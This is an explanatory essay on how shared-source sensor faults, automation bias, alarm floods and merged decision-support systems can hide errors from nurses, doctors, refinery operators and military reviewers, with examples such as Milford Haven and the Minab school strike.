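To notice the error, the nurse needs information that does not come from the gauge, such as a reading from a different cuff or the patient's cold, pale skin. The nurse also has to know that the four displays share a source, because otherwise they seem to be four separate pieces of evidence against the one contrary sign. Finally, the nurse needs a few minutes to fetch and use another cuff. A nurse who has a spare cuff and plenty of time may still see no reason to check if they don't know the displays are linked.

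### What the screen shows and hides

Suppose the patient looks so unwell that the nurse puts the probability of dangerously low blood pressure at 50%, and that each reassuring display is four times as likely when the pressure is fine as when it is too low. Four independent reassuring displays would cut that probability to 0.4%. If all four repeat the reading from the same gauge, they count as one piece of evidence, and the probability is still 20%, which is high enough to justify a second measurement.

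A single score can also mislead by hiding that its inputs disagree. Suppose a risk score is the average of three estimates, based on blood pressure, heart rate and oxygen level.

| Patient | The three estimates | Score on the screen | Independent sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30%, 30%, 30% | 30% | 3 |
| B | 5%, 5%, 80% | 30% | 3 |
| C | 30%, 30%, 30% | 30% | 1 |

Patient B either has a serious problem that affects only one of the measurements or has a faulty sensor. The score alone does not show this, but a screen that also displayed the three estimates would. That screen would not help with patient C, whose estimates agree only because the software corrected all three with the same reading. To distinguish patient C from patient A, the screen would also have to show where the estimates came from, so the system would need to record the origins of its data.

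Showing more values does not always lead people to the source either, as the many cockpit warnings on Lion Air 610 showed.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output without enough scrutiny, even when other evidence contradicts it. Arthur Holland Michel describes how it works in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, his report for the International Committee of the Red Cross on military decision support. After a long run of correct outputs, people tend to dismiss the possibility that the next one is wrong, even if they know the system's error rate. They are also less likely to consider a known weakness of the system when its output confirms what they expected.

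When sensor faults are rare, long runs of good recommendations separate the bad ones. If a fault spoils one recommendation in 1,000 and a nurse sees 20 a day, the nurse will see a bad one once every 50 working days on average.

People can also trust a system too little. According to the ICRC report, even one faulty output can make them disregard later ones that are probably right. A false alarm from a bad gauge could therefore do harm long after a technician has replaced the gauge.

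### An experiment with 223 doctors

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors would notice that an AI system was wrong if the evidence was in front of them. The researchers recruited doctors online and showed them 60 fictional patients with an invented disease, "Lyndsay syndrome". The doctors read that an AI had classified 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to a new treatment and the other 30 as having low sensitivity to it. For each patient, the doctors decided whether to give the treatment and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

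The classification was meaningless, because both groups had the same chance of recovery. In the first experiment the treatment worked equally well for both groups, and in the second it had no effect on either. At the end, the doctors rated the treatment's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the recovery rate with treatment minus the rate without it.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
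|---|---|---|
| Doctors, after exclusions | 105 | 118 |
| Recovery with treatment | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without treatment | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Lowly sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "lowly sensitive" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

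In both experiments, the doctors treated the "highly sensitive" patients more often and thought the treatment worked better for them. In the second experiment, they also rated a useless treatment as substantially effective for both groups of patients. After the first experiment, they rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average. Neither this rating nor their general attitude to AI significantly predicted how they used the treatment.

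In the first experiment, the doctors' choices made the label look right. Because they treated more of the "highly sensitive" patients, about 65% of that group would have recovered, compared with 48% of the other group. A doctor would have had to compare the treated patients in the two groups to see that the label meant nothing. The doctors' choices cannot explain the second experiment, where 70% of patients recovered whether or not they were treated. A doctor who treated 11 of the 30 "lowly sensitive" patients in that experiment would have seen about 13 of the other 19 recover without treatment.

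The evidence each doctor saw was also noisy. In the first experiment, the average doctor treated about 27 patients in one group and 17 in the other. If each patient independently had a 70% chance of recovering, the difference between the two recovery rates had a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points, so a single doctor could hardly have proved that the groups recovered at the same rate. But luck would have favoured each group equally often, so it does not explain why the average ratings leaned towards the AI's label.

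How much the AI mattered is less clear, because Vinas and colleagues had no comparison group that saw the same label from a human expert, and none that saw no label. Their earlier study did not explicitly attribute the label to an AI and found a similar pattern among internet users, so people may trust labels whether or not they come from an AI.

The online task also differed from work in a hospital. The disease was fictional, and the doctors had no patient histories, could only choose whether to treat, and knew nothing about how the AI worked or whether anyone had tested it. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following the AI may have been reasonable given this uncertainty, since doctors learn to follow established protocols unless they have a strong reason not to. The participants also reported their own profession, although both the recruitment platform and the study asked about it.

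The result is still relevant to sensor faults because the doctors had evidence that did not depend on the AI, and this was not enough for them to catch the error. However, the label was wrong from the start, so the experiment does not show whether doctors would notice if a system failed after working for months.

Asking people for their own opinion before they see the AI's might help them catch the error. Vinas and colleagues mention this design but did not test it. Before opening the risk score, a nurse on the ward could record whether the patient looked unwell, which would at least preserve an independent judgement to compare with the score.

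### Does it help to show the uncertainty?

Another remedy is to show how certain the system is. Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy tested this in 2020 by asking people to predict, with help from an AI, whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Some participants also saw the AI's confidence in each prediction. They relied on the AI more when its confidence was high, but their final decisions were no more accurate than those of participants who didn't see it.

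The researchers suggest that judging better when to trust the AI may improve people's decisions only if they know something the AI does not. A nurse who learns that a risk score is uncertain, but has no other way to assess the patient, can only guess.

The experiment used a model's confidence in its own prediction, which doesn't measure the quality of its inputs. A model can stay just as confident when a gauge is faulty. A label such as "arm cuff last checked 14 months ago" might be more useful, because the nurse would know what to check.

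Too many such labels could do harm. The ICRC report warns that detailed information about uncertainty can overload people and worsen their decisions, but that leaving it out can also lead to bad decisions. A single number can't cover every kind of uncertainty, since uncertainty about an object's position differs from uncertainty about its speed.

A screen could instead show the results with and without a suspect reading, as in the pipeline example, but only when the two lead to different advice. This seems sensible, though designers would have to test it with users, who might learn to ignore this message too.

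### Alarm floods

An alarm flood is a burst of alarms that arrive faster than people can handle. Cascading errors can easily cause one, because a single fault may trigger an alarm on every result that depends on it.

A flood preceded the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. *Explosion et incendies Raffinerie Texaco*, a summary by the Belgian government's Direction risques chimiques, describes how it began. After a thunderstorm disrupted the refinery, only one unit kept running. A low-level alarm there led to several valves closing. When the level recovered, one valve stayed shut, although the control room's display showed it as open, and several columns and tanks overfilled.

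The official investigation found that the two operators had to deal with 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. If each alarm took ten seconds to read and judge, two people sharing the work would have needed about 23 minutes.

According to *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's safety regulator, HSE, the excessive number of alarms made the operators' response less effective. The control panel's graphics lacked the process overviews the operators needed, and staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. The summary also lists poor maintenance and a plant modification that nobody had properly assessed, so the alarms were only part of the problem.

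IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, concludes that a plant should have no more alarms than an operator can effectively monitor. Software could also group alarms by origin. If 40 alarms depend on one gauge, the screen could show one line for the gauge and list the 40 alarms beneath it. The software should not delete them, because one of them might also have a real cause.

Grouping the alarms might not have revealed the valve's false "open" signal at Milford Haven, because the plant was overfilling and many of the alarms were probably correct. The operators needed to compare that signal with the flow through the valve, and an overview screen could have shown the two side by side.

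### One recommendation to accept or reject

People can't assess all the messages in an alarm flood, but a system that merges everything into one recommendation can leave them too little to examine. Holland Michel makes this argument in the ICRC report about decisions to use military force.

With separate tools, one program might detect a possible target, another estimate its importance, a third simulate the effects of an attack and a fourth propose a weapon. People can examine each result before passing it on. A merged system does all four and recommends a single plan, which the user can only approve or reject. According to Holland Michel, the user is then, in practice, deciding only whether to trust the system. That decision gets harder with every function added, because each relies on its own assumptions.

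Linking the programs also removes places where someone could stop an error. If one program wrongly identifies a threat and automatically passes that finding to a planning program, the second program may produce a sound plan for a threat that does not exist. The ICRC report warns that such an error could easily cascade, and that the fewer people left to catch it would probably be unable to assess every part of the result.

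If each of four reviewers has an independent 30% chance of catching an error, there is a 76% chance that at least one of them will catch it, compared with 30% for a single reviewer at the end. But four reviewers who all rely on the same false record may do little better than one, so separate review steps protect against an error only if they bring in different information.

Sometimes a reviewer has this information but does not use it. In June 2015, an airstrike on a vehicle-bomb factory in Al Hawijah, Iraq, killed 70 civilians. The software that estimated the damage did not account for secondary explosions. A military official later said that anyone who knew what the factory made should not have assumed the estimate was accurate. This error did not require a faulty sensor, and a user could have caught it just by knowing what the software left out.

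The opposing argument is that these systems let commanders consider more information. International humanitarian law requires commanders to take all feasible precautions to avoid harming civilians and to assess information from all available sources. Software can search far more images and reports than a human team can, without getting tired. In one study that the ICRC report cites, a planning tool cut planning time from 16 hours to 20 minutes. A commander could use the hours saved to check the plan.

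But commanders may use them to make more decisions. The ICRC report quotes a former Israeli official as saying that people used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, while a system called Gospel produced 100 a day. At that rate, even a large team would have little time to check each target. Automation can also add work. Another study the report cites found that target-recognition software tended to increase operators' workload in three field exercises and in Bosnia, because the operators lost context they normally used.

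Both arguments could be right about different systems. A system that adds a source and leaves time to check it can improve a decision, while one that only combines existing sources into a faster answer may make an error harder to see. In its comments on Holland Michel's findings, the ICRC recommends that users be able to understand and challenge the output, compare it with another source and take time to deliberate. If the software withholds its advice because the data are doubtful, users need this time even more.

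Holland Michel's argument is mainly about where the technology is heading, and one expert he interviewed pointed out that many military personnel still have roles that involve only one of these functions. The argument also applies outside the military. A hospital nurse given a risk score that combines ten measurements faces much the same choice.

### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, a US strike hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran. It killed an estimated 120 children, according to The Decoder. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that a UN mission put total deaths at 157. The US military was using the Maven Smart System, which *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes as a program for data fusion and decision support that helped identify targets and choose weapons.

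Press reports trace the error to an old U.S. record that classified the building as a naval facility. An analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, but The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that the analyst's note went unseen and that the systems did not communicate with each other. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* points out that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old and new satellite images.

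Other reports suggest that there were warnings. CNN's sources said that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence and that officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If this is correct, the platform displayed the quality of its inputs, but this did not prevent the strike.

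In September, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators blamed faulty intelligence, outdated images and excessive reliance on Maven, according to *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*. The same month, Outlook India reported that Palantir, which makes Maven, said there was no evidence that its software was at fault. In October, retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek.

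Nobody has established that a faulty sensor or a cascade between sensor streams contributed. Based on press reports, the closest parallel among the earlier cases is the outdated line status in the 2003 blackout.
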